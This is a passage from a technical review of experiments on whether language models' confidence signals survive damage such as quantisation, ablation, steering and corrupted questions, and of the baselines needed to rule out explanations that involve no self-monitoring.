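The stability of AUROC is less remarkable than the paper suggests. The subjects ranked in the same order in both versions, but with only four subjects that would happen by chance one time in 24, and at 16 bits the top three were within 0.012 of each other. More importantly, the damage was slight, so this was an easy test of whether the signal survives.

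*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much higher scores under stronger quantisation. Aiersilan loaded Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with four bits per weight and trained linear probes on their hidden states. Probes on the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 on four datasets of true and false statements or answers.

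These results do not show that a confidence signal survived quantisation. All the models were quantised to four bits and none was compared with its full-precision version, so quantisation could have lowered the scores, raised them or left them unchanged. The probes were also tested on answers that came with the datasets, rather than the models' own answers. A probe can learn to detect false statements given to a model without being able to predict the model's own mistakes. At most, the study shows that a probe fitted to a quantised model can extract information about truth from it.

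### Corrupting the question instead of the model

A model can also fail because its input is bad. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, swapped neighbouring characters in GSM8K maths problems and measured how accuracy and confidence changed. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and fill in its positions in order of confidence instead of writing from left to right. They also tested two ordinary transformers, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens.

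The typos cut the accuracy of LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model, from 0.560 to 0.373, but its average confidence hardly changed, falling from 0.988 to 0.982. Its confidence also became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.666 to 0.575. AUROC fell further in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, from 0.741 to 0.628, but remained higher than LLaDA's. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell only from 0.624 to 0.612.

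Rescaling LLaDA's scores reduced ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 but, since the order of the answers stayed the same, left AUROC at 0.575.

Yadav and colleagues then trained a logistic probe on LLaDA's hidden states, averaged over the answer. They trained it on clean questions and questions corrupted at a severity of 0.15, and applied it without refitting to other levels of corruption.

| Test questions | AUROC of raw confidence | AUROC of frozen probe |
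|---|---|---|
| Severity 0.05 | 0.627 | 0.766 |
| Severity 0.10 | 0.614 | 0.747 |
| Severity 0.15 (as in training) | 0.575 | 0.720 |
| Severity 0.30 | 0.671 | 0.740 |
| Science questions with typos | 0.483 | 0.503 |

The probe did better than raw confidence at every severity, so the hidden states held information about correctness that the output probabilities lacked. It failed on the science questions, but a probe refitted to them beat raw confidence by 0.105. The direction that separated right answers from wrong ones in maths was apparently of little use for science. A frozen probe might fail for the same reason wherever damage changes the kind of question a model can answer.

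This is a weaker test than applying a probe from an intact model to a damaged one, because the probe's training data included corrupted questions and it had already learned to recognise some failures. Chance also affects the results. When Yadav and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four different sets of typos, refitting the probe each time, its average gain on maths problems was 0.073. One of the four gains was negative, and the average was not significantly above zero. Refitted probes helped on only five of eleven datasets.

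The probe partly measures how difficult the question is. A probe that used only the question's hidden states, from before any answer was generated, had an AUROC of 0.647. Including the answer raised this significantly, to 0.720. Another classifier used hidden states to tell corrupted questions from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986, but its score was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.548.

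Corrupting the question, like erasing its subject in causal tracing, leaves every layer working, so the results cannot show whether confidence would survive damage to the model itself. The corruption can also change the correct answer. The swaps altered at least one number in 54% of the problems, and a model that correctly solved an altered problem would be marked wrong even though its high confidence was justified. Yadav and colleagues found that raw confidence did no better on the problems whose numbers were intact, with an AUROC of 0.550 against 0.732 for the probe, so altered numbers don't explain the gap between the two signals.

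Each corrupted question has a clean version, so the same data could be used for a flipped-item test, with the probe's scores on the clean versions as the baseline.

### Does confidence fail early or late?

A confidence signal that outlasted a task might just be easier to preserve, since some abilities survive damage better than others for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, measured 16 tasks in eight models under seven kinds of damage. They added noise to weights, zeroed weights, removed neurons or whole layers at random, and applied three common compression methods at increasing strength.

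They expressed each result as the share of above-chance accuracy that remained, $c_m$, and fitted the curve

$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)}$$

Here $h(d)$ is the strength of the damage at dose $d$, which is the same for every task in a given model, and $n_m$ is the fragility of task $m$. A task that is twice as fragile reaches any given level of loss at half the damage strength. Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under the three compression methods matched almost as closely, with a correlation of 0.875.

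The tasks Wang and Bagci describe do not include a confidence signal, so their results bear on confidence only by inference. The answer format is the clearest reason confidence might seem robust. They asked for each answer in four ways: choosing it from a list, writing it, writing it inside a structured template, and writing it twice. Under random damage, the typical fragility of writing the answer was 1.5 times that of choosing it. The ratio rose to 2.5 with the template and to 8 when the answer was written twice.

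If damage leaves 60% of the above-chance ability to choose an answer, the curve predicts that about 46% of the ability to write it will remain, and only 2% of the ability to write it twice. If a researcher asks a damaged model to write trivia answers and then judge whether each one is true or false, the judgement may last longer simply because it requires choosing rather than writing. A fairer experiment would make the trivia questions multiple-choice as well. Stated confidence, by contrast, is at a disadvantage because the model must write a rating in the right form. A probe has an advantage over any task that requires writing, because it requires none.

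Other results suggest that confidence could fail early. Wang and Bagci found that performance on a task survives more degradation when the intact model has a wide margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong option. The average margin explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. Confidence signals often have AUROCs of only 0.6 to 0.8 even in intact models, so their margin may be small. Because the format suggests that confidence would fail late, the order of failure has to be measured.

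The margin was much less useful for predicting which individual facts a model would lose. Among questions about capital cities and science that the intact model answered correctly, the margin's correlation with survival under compression was only 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for the answer's frequency in training text. For these facts, the intact model's confidence would probably predict fewer flips than the quantisation results of Proskurina and colleagues suggest.

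Damage also changed the kind of mistakes models made. When a model named the wrong capital, that city was usually more common in training text than the correct one. This fits the report of overconfidence from partial memory, because a signal that tracks familiarity may give a familiar wrong answer a high score. Yes/no answers drifted towards the more common word. If the same drift affects a model that judges its own answers as true or false, its average confidence could rise or fall without any change in how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

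The shared order did not hold well for long tasks such as writing code or multi-step reasoning, and under GPTQ, one of the compression methods, it did not carry over from one model to another. An ability can also look robust because accuracy was low to begin with. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, randomly switched off parts of 19 small transformers while they ran. Heavy damage lowered accuracy by 27 points on memory tasks but by only one point on reasoning tasks. But the reasoning questions had two options, so guessing would score about 0.5, and even the five best models scored only between 0.46 and 0.67 under light damage. Most models therefore had almost no room to get worse.

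That technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, estimates confidence by running the damaged model many times and treating disagreement between runs as uncertainty. Caiado and Hahsler measured how stable accuracy was across 100 runs, which does not show whether disagreement predicts errors. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly stable but may be right only half the time.

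Confidence could survive damage to the whole network that destroys task performance even if both rely on the same components, because the task may need those components to work more precisely. To show that confidence has separate circuits, researchers would also have to find damage that destroys confidence but leaves task performance intact.

### The studies compared

| Study and models | Damage | Confidence measure | Change in task performance | Change in confidence | What it tests |
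|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropeano and colleagues: five models, 4B–8B | Up to 16 attention layers removed | Probability of chosen answer | Mistral, ARC Challenge: 0.50 → 0.37 | ECE 0.31 → 0.41 | Calibration and, indirectly, average level |
| *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*: models not named in abstract | Smaller size, memory loss, shortened reasoning, quantisation | Not named in abstract | "Substantial" loss | Stays high in narrow bands | Average level and calibration |
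| Cacioli: Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 → about 5 bits per weight | Average token log-probability | d′ down in three subjects, up in one | AUROC changes by at most 0.04 | Discrimination after mild damage |
| Aiersilan: three models, 7B–8B | 4 bits per weight | Probe on supplied answers | No full-precision comparison | AUROC 0.90–1.00 after quantisation | Decoding, without a baseline |
| Yadav and colleagues: LLaDA 8B | Typos in questions, model intact | Token probabilities | 0.56 → 0.37 | Mean 0.988 → 0.982, AUROC 0.67 → 0.58 | Average level and discrimination |
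| Yadav and colleagues: LLaDA 8B | Four levels of typos, model intact | Frozen probe, trained partly on typos | Falls as typos increase | AUROC 0.72–0.77 | Decoding across levels of corruption |
| Wang and Bagci: eight models | Four random kinds of damage, three compression methods | None | Tasks fail in a shared order | Not measured | Whether some abilities are easier to preserve |
| Caiado and Hahsler: 19 models, up to 355M | Random parts switched off during use | Stability of accuracy across 100 runs | Memory −27 points, reasoning −1 | No test against errors | Stability only |

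## Damaging the confidence signal instead of the task

A confidence signal that survives damage to task performance may just be harder to break, so one kind of damage cannot show that confidence and task performance have different mechanisms. Suppose a researcher removes five attention heads, and the model's accuracy on arithmetic falls from 0.70 to 0.20 while the AUROC of its confidence falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. The researcher also needs to find damage that brings the AUROC close to 0.5 but leaves accuracy near 0.70. Neuropsychologists, who compare patients with different brain injuries, call this pair of results a double dissociation.

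### What damage in both directions can show

Suppose accuracy and AUROC both depend on a single resource, such as the share of one circuit that still works, and neither rises when the resource shrinks. Let $r_A$ be the amount left after damage A, which ruins arithmetic, and $r_B$ the amount left after damage B, which ruins confidence. Accuracy is higher after damage B, so $r_B > r_A$. AUROC is higher after damage A, so $r_A > r_B$. These inequalities contradict each other, so accuracy and AUROC must depend on at least two things that can fail separately. With only one kind of damage there is no contradiction, because one ability may need less of the resource than the other.

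Wang and Bagci's failure curve is a single-resource account in which each task in a model has a fixed fragility, so the more fragile task always fails first. A double dissociation would be an exception.

Task performance and confidence can fail separately even if both depend on the same vector. If a model uses the vector's direction to choose its answer and the vector's length to set its confidence, damage to one can spare the other. A double dissociation therefore doesn't prove that the two rely on separate circuits. It also doesn't show that the model monitors itself. A signal that tracked task performance would probably change when the task failed, so a confidence score that task damage leaves completely unchanged is a poor candidate for self-monitoring.

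An experiment's design can also guarantee that accuracy won't fall, as when the researcher intervenes only after the model has answered. Similarly, a probe's output cannot change if the probe reads a layer before the damage. Intervening where the model states its confidence may garble the rating but leave the underlying information intact in earlier layers.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

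Some neurons in a language model's last layer affect how confident its predictions are but rarely change what it predicts. Earlier researchers had found these "entropy neurons", and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but very little direct effect on the logits, because the matrix that converts the final vector into logits maps certain directions to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so such directions.

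They affect the output through the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. Anything added in an ignored direction increases that size, and so shrinks the part of the vector that the matrix does read. Suppose that part has length 3 and the ignored directions are empty. If an entropy neuron adds 5.2 at right angles to it, the total length becomes $\sqrt{3^2 + 5.2^2}$, or about 6. Normalisation then divides by twice as much as before, which halves every logit. In general, if the logits change by a factor $c$, the probabilities become

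$$P_k = \frac{e^{c z_k}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j}}$$

With three tokens whose logits are 3, 1 and 0, the results are as follows.

| Factor $c$ | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 2, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.91 |

Multiplying the logits by any positive factor keeps them in the same order, so the first token is always the most likely. A model that always picks the top token would give the same answer in all three cases, but sampling can change the answer. If the first token is the right answer, halving the logits lowers its chance of being sampled from 84% to 63%. An experiment that tries to change confidence while holding accuracy fixed should therefore not sample its answers.

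To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation factor at its original value. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much, and in some cases most, of the ablation's effect on loss. They found similar neurons in four other model families, including Llama 2 7B, where ablating them changed the entropy of the output but rarely the predicted token. In text that repeats itself, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

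They also discovered "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons also change confidence, but they could change which token is most likely, because they affect common and rare tokens differently.

Removing entropy neurons could therefore change a model's confidence without changing its answer. That would not show that the model has a separate monitor, because the neurons only rescale the gaps between logits that the rest of the network has produced. If each question has two possible answers and the gaps are all rescaled by the same factor, the rescaling changes calibration without affecting AUROC. Kumaran and colleagues, in their study of stated confidence, point out that the work on these neurons left open how the model computes the confidence signal.

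### Interventions just after the answer

In experiments on Gemma 3 27B, replacing the hidden state at the newline after the answer with an average partly disrupted the model's confidence ratings, but doing the same one token later did not. The disruption was greatest at layer 25 of 62. Replacing the hidden state at the token where the model gives its rating had an effect only after layer 30, which is consistent with the information moving from the newline to that token.

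The model had answered the questions in an earlier run, and the researchers put each finished answer into a new prompt that asked for a rating. The result therefore does not show whether the damage affects only confidence or would have spoiled the answers too.

Swapping hidden states between questions gave clearer evidence that the newline carries confidence information. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline state of a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the model's confidence rating fell, and the opposite swap raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, so inserting a vector from another question does not fully explain them.

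In another control, they intervened on the hidden state at the colon immediately before the answer, where the model picks its first answer token. This had no effect on the confidence rating. The result suggests that the model evaluates the answer from the answer's own tokens after writing it, rather than just reading out confidence from the process that chose it. The evaluation could still use many of the same layers and heads that produced the answer.

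In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the newline state also helps the model detect its mistakes. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct, yes or no. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers measured error detection by d′, with accepted right answers as hits and accepted wrong answers as false alarms.

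For the causal tests, they used 1,000 questions, on which d′ was 1.17. They replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages, which removed the information about what the answer was, and d′ fell to 0.09. They then put back a single hidden state from the undamaged run.

| Position restored | Best layer | d′ after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
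| One token after the newline | none | no recovery |
| Nine tokens after the newline | none | no recovery |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the newline state recovered $(0.89 - 0.09)/(1.17 - 0.09)$, or 74%, of the lost ability. This state can therefore support most of the model's error detection when information about the answer is missing everywhere else.

However, the model does not need the newline state. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced only that state with an average and left the answer tokens intact, d′ changed by at most 0.062 at any layer. Replacing the state at the answer's last token had a far larger effect, lowering d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when they replaced only the last token's state and 0.31 when they also replaced the newline state. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so losing the newline state matters only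 when the last token's state is also missing.

The damage at the answer's last token is hard to interpret as damage to confidence, because that token also carries part of the answer. If the model's representation of the answer is distorted, its confidence estimate will be poor even if its ability to evaluate answers is intact. For this reason, Kumaran and colleagues regard the newline as the cleaner place to study evaluation.

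Redundancy may be even greater in models that reason in writing. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging the newline state had no effect on stated confidence, but restoring that state after corrupting the question, reasoning and answer still recovered much of the rating. According to the stated-confidence study, the written reasoning probably held the same information. An ablation that does not change confidence may therefore have removed only one of several copies of the information.

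### Steering and ablating confidence directions

Other researchers intervene on directions instead of whole hidden states. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the hidden state,

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

and tests whether more or less of it changes the model's behaviour. Ablating the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* reports finding directions that track the uncertainty in the model's answer logits on factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation, where the model hands a question over instead of answering it. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated, while ablating them had weaker and more selective effects. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but concludes that the directions are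 sufficient to influence delegation and "not uniquely necessary".

Overlapping copies of the uncertainty signal would produce this pattern. Suppose a model delegates when the average of three copies exceeds 0.3. On a hard question, each copy is 0.6, and setting one to zero lowers the average only to 0.4, so the model still delegates. On an easy question, each copy is 0.1, but steering one up to 1.0 raises the average to 0.4, so the model delegates. Steering the direction therefore changes the model's decision even though ablating it does not. Removing a single direction is weak evidence in any case, because a layer can hold the same information in other directions.

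*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a study of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, comes closer to damaging confidence while sparing the task. Its abstract reports that causal interventions changed the model's confidence reports while "largely preserving answer accuracy". The study compares each report with the model's uncertainty when it answers the same question in a separate run. The accuracy result is evidence that the intervention spared the task only if the intervention was also active in the answering run. If it was active only while the model reported its confidence, it could not have affected the answers.

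Even if the answers were at risk, the study's other results are evidence against two unrelated mechanisms. The directions behind confidence reports aligned with those for answer certainty, and training the model only to decide between answering and delegating also improved its stated confidence. The paper's interpretation is that training routes an existing uncertainty signal into reports and decisions. Damage to such a route could make the reports useless without affecting the uncertainty signal itself.

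### Raising a model's estimate that it can solve a problem

In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence affects its task performance. They trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B to predict from the hidden state at a problem's last token whether the model would solve it. They called the probe's output the model's "solvability belief". The 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems were balanced for length and topic so that the probes could not rely on either. The probes were right 70% to 75% of the time, and more complex probes did no better than logistic ones.

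They then steered the hidden state along the probe's own weight vector on problems that the probe expected the model to fail.

| Task | Probe's output, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Coding | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Planning | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1% → 13.1% |

Accuracy did not change significantly on any task. Steering in the other direction on problems the model could solve did not change accuracy either. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the belief is "a passive observer" of the model's problem-solving.

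The large shift in the probe's output is less impressive than it looks. With weights $w$ and bias $b$, steering changes the number inside the logistic function to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha w) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

To move an output from 0.04 to 0.97, the last term must be about 6.7. A large enough $\alpha$ will make it that large for any probe, including one that reads something the model never uses. The shift therefore does not show that the model's own estimate of its chances changed. An independent check would be to ask the steered model how confident it is, or to see whether it declines fewer problems.

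The last term is also the same for every problem, so it affects only the probe's calibration. A double dissociation would require damaging the signal's ability to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, and the experiment did not do this.

It is also unsurprising that higher confidence failed to produce solutions, since raising a model's confidence does not give it a skill it lacks. The steering towards "unsolved" is more informative because it did not make any correct answers wrong, as it should have if solving a problem depended on this direction.

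Sanyal and colleagues explain the lack of effect by geometry. They measure how many directions a set of hidden states effectively uses with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction. It is 2 if two directions vary equally and the rest not at all, and near 1 if a single direction dominates. The ratio was 34 to 44 at the end of the problem and 16 to 18 while the model wrote its solution. In their view, a push along one direction in the larger space cannot alter a process confined to the smaller one. That does not follow, because a process that varies along few directions can still depend on a single number computed earlier.

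### Readable directions and causal directions

Steering with a probe's weights has a more general problem, because the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is the property plus some noise, $x = c + n$, and the second is the noise alone, $y = n$. The best probe has weights $(1, -1)$, because $x - y$ recovers $c$ perfectly. But when $c$ rises from 0 to 1, only $x$ changes, so the average difference between states with $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ is $(1, 0)$. A push of length 1 along the probe's weights moves $x$ by only 0.71 and also moves $y$, which doesn't depend on the property.

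Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ describes how the hidden states vary within each class. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction cancels noise as $x - y$ does. When it is very large, the direction becomes the plain difference $\Delta\mu$. To compare directions fairly, they chose strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

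For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while $\Delta\mu$ reached 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best along directions closer to $\Delta\mu$. This separation between the best directions for probing and steering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as steering along $\Delta\mu$ did.

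A direction with 21% of the effect still has a weak effect, so this result alone cannot explain why Sanyal and colleagues found none. But it is a good reason to repeat their experiment using the difference between solved and unsolved problems as the steering direction. For sentiment, moreover, the best probe steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$. The property closest to confidence was "unknown", meaning that none of six attempts at a question was correct. For that property, the probe direction raised abstention about as much as $\Delta\mu$ in Qwen and Gemma, and less in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, so a trained logistic probe could behave differently.

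The error-detection study gives a clearer example of information that is readable but not causal. Probes could predict the model's yes-or-no verdict from the token after the newline and from a later token, but restoring the hidden state at either position did not improve error detection. A confidence probe at such a position might still work under an intervention only because the model was not using the information it reads.

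Comparing the weights of two probes can't replace an intervention. In the same study, the weights of the error-detection probe were nearly at right angles to those of a P(IK) probe (cosine 0.007). Kumaran and colleagues take this to confirm that error detection is geometrically independent of the model's knowledge. But in Jiang's example of a hidden state that stores one value twice, two probes, one for each copy, would read the same value even though their weights were exactly at right angles.

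### Agents with a separate confidence module

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* provides the clearest example of losing the confidence signal with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the self-model from its agents lowered AUROC from 0.92 to 0.50, while accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%. The agents are small, purpose-built networks that move around a grid and report which of two cues they saw. Each has a convolutional network that processes the view, a recurrent network with 64 units that provides memory, and a workspace that stores information in four slots of 16 numbers each.

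```
view --> memory --> workspace --> action
            |           |            |
            +-----------+------------+--> self-model --> confidence
```

The self-model converts 89 numbers describing the memory, the workspace, the action scores and the agent's uncertainty into 64 numbers, which are the only input to the confidence output. Removing the self-model replaces those 64 numbers with zeros, which fixes confidence at about 0.54. Replacing them with noise or shuffling them also lowered AUROC to about 0.50, which is chance level, so the confidence signal depended on the content of the self-model's output and not just on activity in that pathway.

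Accuracy survived because the route from view to action bypasses the self-model. The agent was wired this way for that purpose. In another experiment, the standard version of the agent also takes its actions from the self-model, so removing the module there would presumably ruin both accuracy and confidence. The paper describes its prediction as a double dissociation but demonstrates only one direction, because none of the damage it reports ruins the task while leaving confidence informative.

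Pretrained language models have no known separate confidence module. Their layers all write to the same residual stream, and later layers can use that information for the answer, for confidence or for both. The agents were also trained with a loss for predicting whether their own decision would be correct, whereas language models are pretrained only to predict text. The agents show what the damage would look like if a language model had a separate confidence module, but they are not evidence that language models have one.

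### Testing both directions in one language model

None of these experiments shows a double dissociation in a language model. A researcher could look for one by extending Bair and colleagues' search for the attention heads behind Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic. A second regression on the same runs would estimate how each head affects the AUROC of a confidence signal. The researcher would then remove the heads that matter most for accuracy from one copy of the model and the heads that matter most for AUROC from another, and test both copies on new questions. The result might look like this invented example.

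| Heads removed | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Chosen to lower accuracy | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Chosen to lower AUROC | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The 0.69 in the third row is meaningful only if the damage is active while the model answers. Interpreting the 0.56 also requires a refitted probe, in case the information has only moved, and interpreting the 0.77 requires the flipped-item test, in case the signal only predicts old errors.

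The search would need more data than the original, which used 100 questions for each set of heads. With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.1, which is too wide to detect the effect of most individual heads. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about ±0.03.

A failed search, in which every set of heads that lowered AUROC also lowered accuracy, would be harder to interpret. The confidence signal and task performance might depend on the same mechanism, or the signal might have so many copies that only damage severe enough to break the whole model could remove them all.

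## Ruling out explanations that need no self-monitoring

A confidence signal can survive the loss of task performance even if the model isn't monitoring itself. The probe may be picking up how hard the question looks, information already present in the output probabilities, or a mistake in the text. Confidence may also be easier to decode from the model's activations than an answer is. More than one of these explanations can be true, and most of the baselines that test them take far less compute than the ablation runs.

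### The probe reads how hard the question looks

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and an intact model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy has an AUROC of 0.74 for predicting which answers are right. Damage then cuts the model's success rates to 30% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. The probe's scores do not change, and its AUROC is still 0.66, although it has no information about the damage. Among the easy questions alone, it predicts which answers are right no better than chance.

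The wording of a question often reveals how hard it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in test sets that mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can do well on such a set by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong even though the facts were probably in its training data. It also trains a logistic regression on features of the prompt, such as year, domain, length and keywords, and attributes to the hidden states only the probe's improvement over the best baseline of this kind. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this control.

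The gain from using hidden states can be small. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on 35,854 hard maths problems. Its confidence probe uses hidden states from the model's written reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be right. The paper compares this probe with classifiers that use only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number of sentences.

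| AUROC for predicting a correct final answer | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, gradient-boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Confidence probe, after removing the effects of difficulty, length and three other variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by 0.05. The gap was about 0.036, which is below that margin but reliably above zero. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by a similar amount, so the hidden states did add some information. The probe would have cleared the 0.05 margin in both models if the logistic regression had been the only baseline.

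The last row of the table shows that difficulty and length explain part of the probe's success, but its AUROC stays above 0.72 after accounting for them. Some of the remaining success may still come from difficulty, because the difficulty levels are supplied with the problems and may not capture what makes a problem hard for a particular model.

A signal that monitored the reasoning should also react when the reasoning goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues found the step from which sampled continuations almost never reached the right answer. In the 8B model, the probe's estimate was 0.035 lower at that step than at other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps similarly far into the reasoning. In the 4B model, there was no detectable difference between that step and steps similarly far into the reasoning. Most of the apparent reaction therefore came from how far the reasoning had progressed.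 However, the probe may have missed part of a real reaction, because the stored hidden states came from up to about 500 tokens before the end of each step.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this in models that pass the text through the same layers several times. Across different questions, a probe on the hidden states distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.683, against 0.681 for a baseline that used the output's log-probabilities and features of the question. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by only about 0.05. But in 73 same-question pairs, the probe picked the right answer 74.0% of the time (95% interval 63.6% to 83.1%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

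Difficulty cannot explain that result, but the position of the conclusion in the text might. In a second set of 237 pairs, the correct answer stated its conclusion later than the incorrect one in 78% of cases. The probe may have been detecting how soon the model would commit to an answer.

A model can also appear to introspect when it is only using information in its input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which Ji-An and colleagues computed a label for each sentence from a model's hidden states. The model saw some labelled sentences in its prompt and had to predict the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input embeddings, the token vectors before any layer has changed them. For one version of the task, the classifiers' accuracy closely followed the model's, so success did not require access to later hidden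 states.

In a related task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B had to predict how strongly its hidden states favoured each of two conflicting facts. It was right 48% of the time for one fact and 42% for the other. Classifiers that used only the embeddings of two names were right 57% and 50% of the time, though the classifiers had 450 training examples and the model had only 30 in its prompt. The result shows that the input held enough information for the task, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that information.

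Singh and colleagues also shuffled the labels before training the probe that defines the task, so the probe's direction in the hidden states no longer had any meaning. The model's accuracy at predicting the new labels fell close to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. But tracking an arbitrary direction would be of little use to a model, so this failure does not rule out access to something useful, such as confidence.

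In an ablation experiment, the damaged run's signal has to predict that run's errors better than two baselines do. One is a classifier trained on the question text and the damaged model's right and wrong answers. The other is the intact model's score for the same question. In the invented example, both baselines could reach 0.66, in which case the surviving signal would add nothing. The flipped-item test includes the intact model's score but not the text-only classifier.

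A text-only baseline is limited because the text fully determines the hidden states, as Subhnil and colleagues point out for their own models. In principle, a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. The text also determines the hidden states of a model with one fixed kind of damage. An experimenter can break this link by removing a different random set of components in each run, so that the model gets the same question right in some runs and wrong in others. If the signal separates the right runs from the wrong ones, question difficulty cannot be the reason.

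Damaging some sets of components harms the model more than damaging others, so the signal might be tracking how severe the damage is. The analysis should therefore compare runs whose damage leaves the model with similar overall accuracy. All runs of the same question must also go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a classifier can memorise how often the model gets that question right.

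### The signal repeats the output probability

The hidden state at the last layer determines the logits, so a probe there can learn to approximate the top token's probability. A probe at an earlier layer can too, if the model has already computed its answer by then. The probe's confidence signal could survive damage because the model's output still spreads probability more widely on questions it gets wrong. That signal would not be evidence of a monitor beyond the ordinary output.

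Partial correlation tests this by asking whether the signal still predicts errors among cases with the same output confidence. To compute it, a researcher predicts the signal from output confidence and keeps the residuals, the part that the prediction misses. The researcher does the same for the measure of error and then correlates the two sets of residuals. With signal $s$, error $e$ and output confidence $z$, the result is

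$$r_{se \cdot z} = \frac{r_{se} - r_{sz}\, r_{ez}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sz}^2)(1 - r_{ez}^2)}}$$

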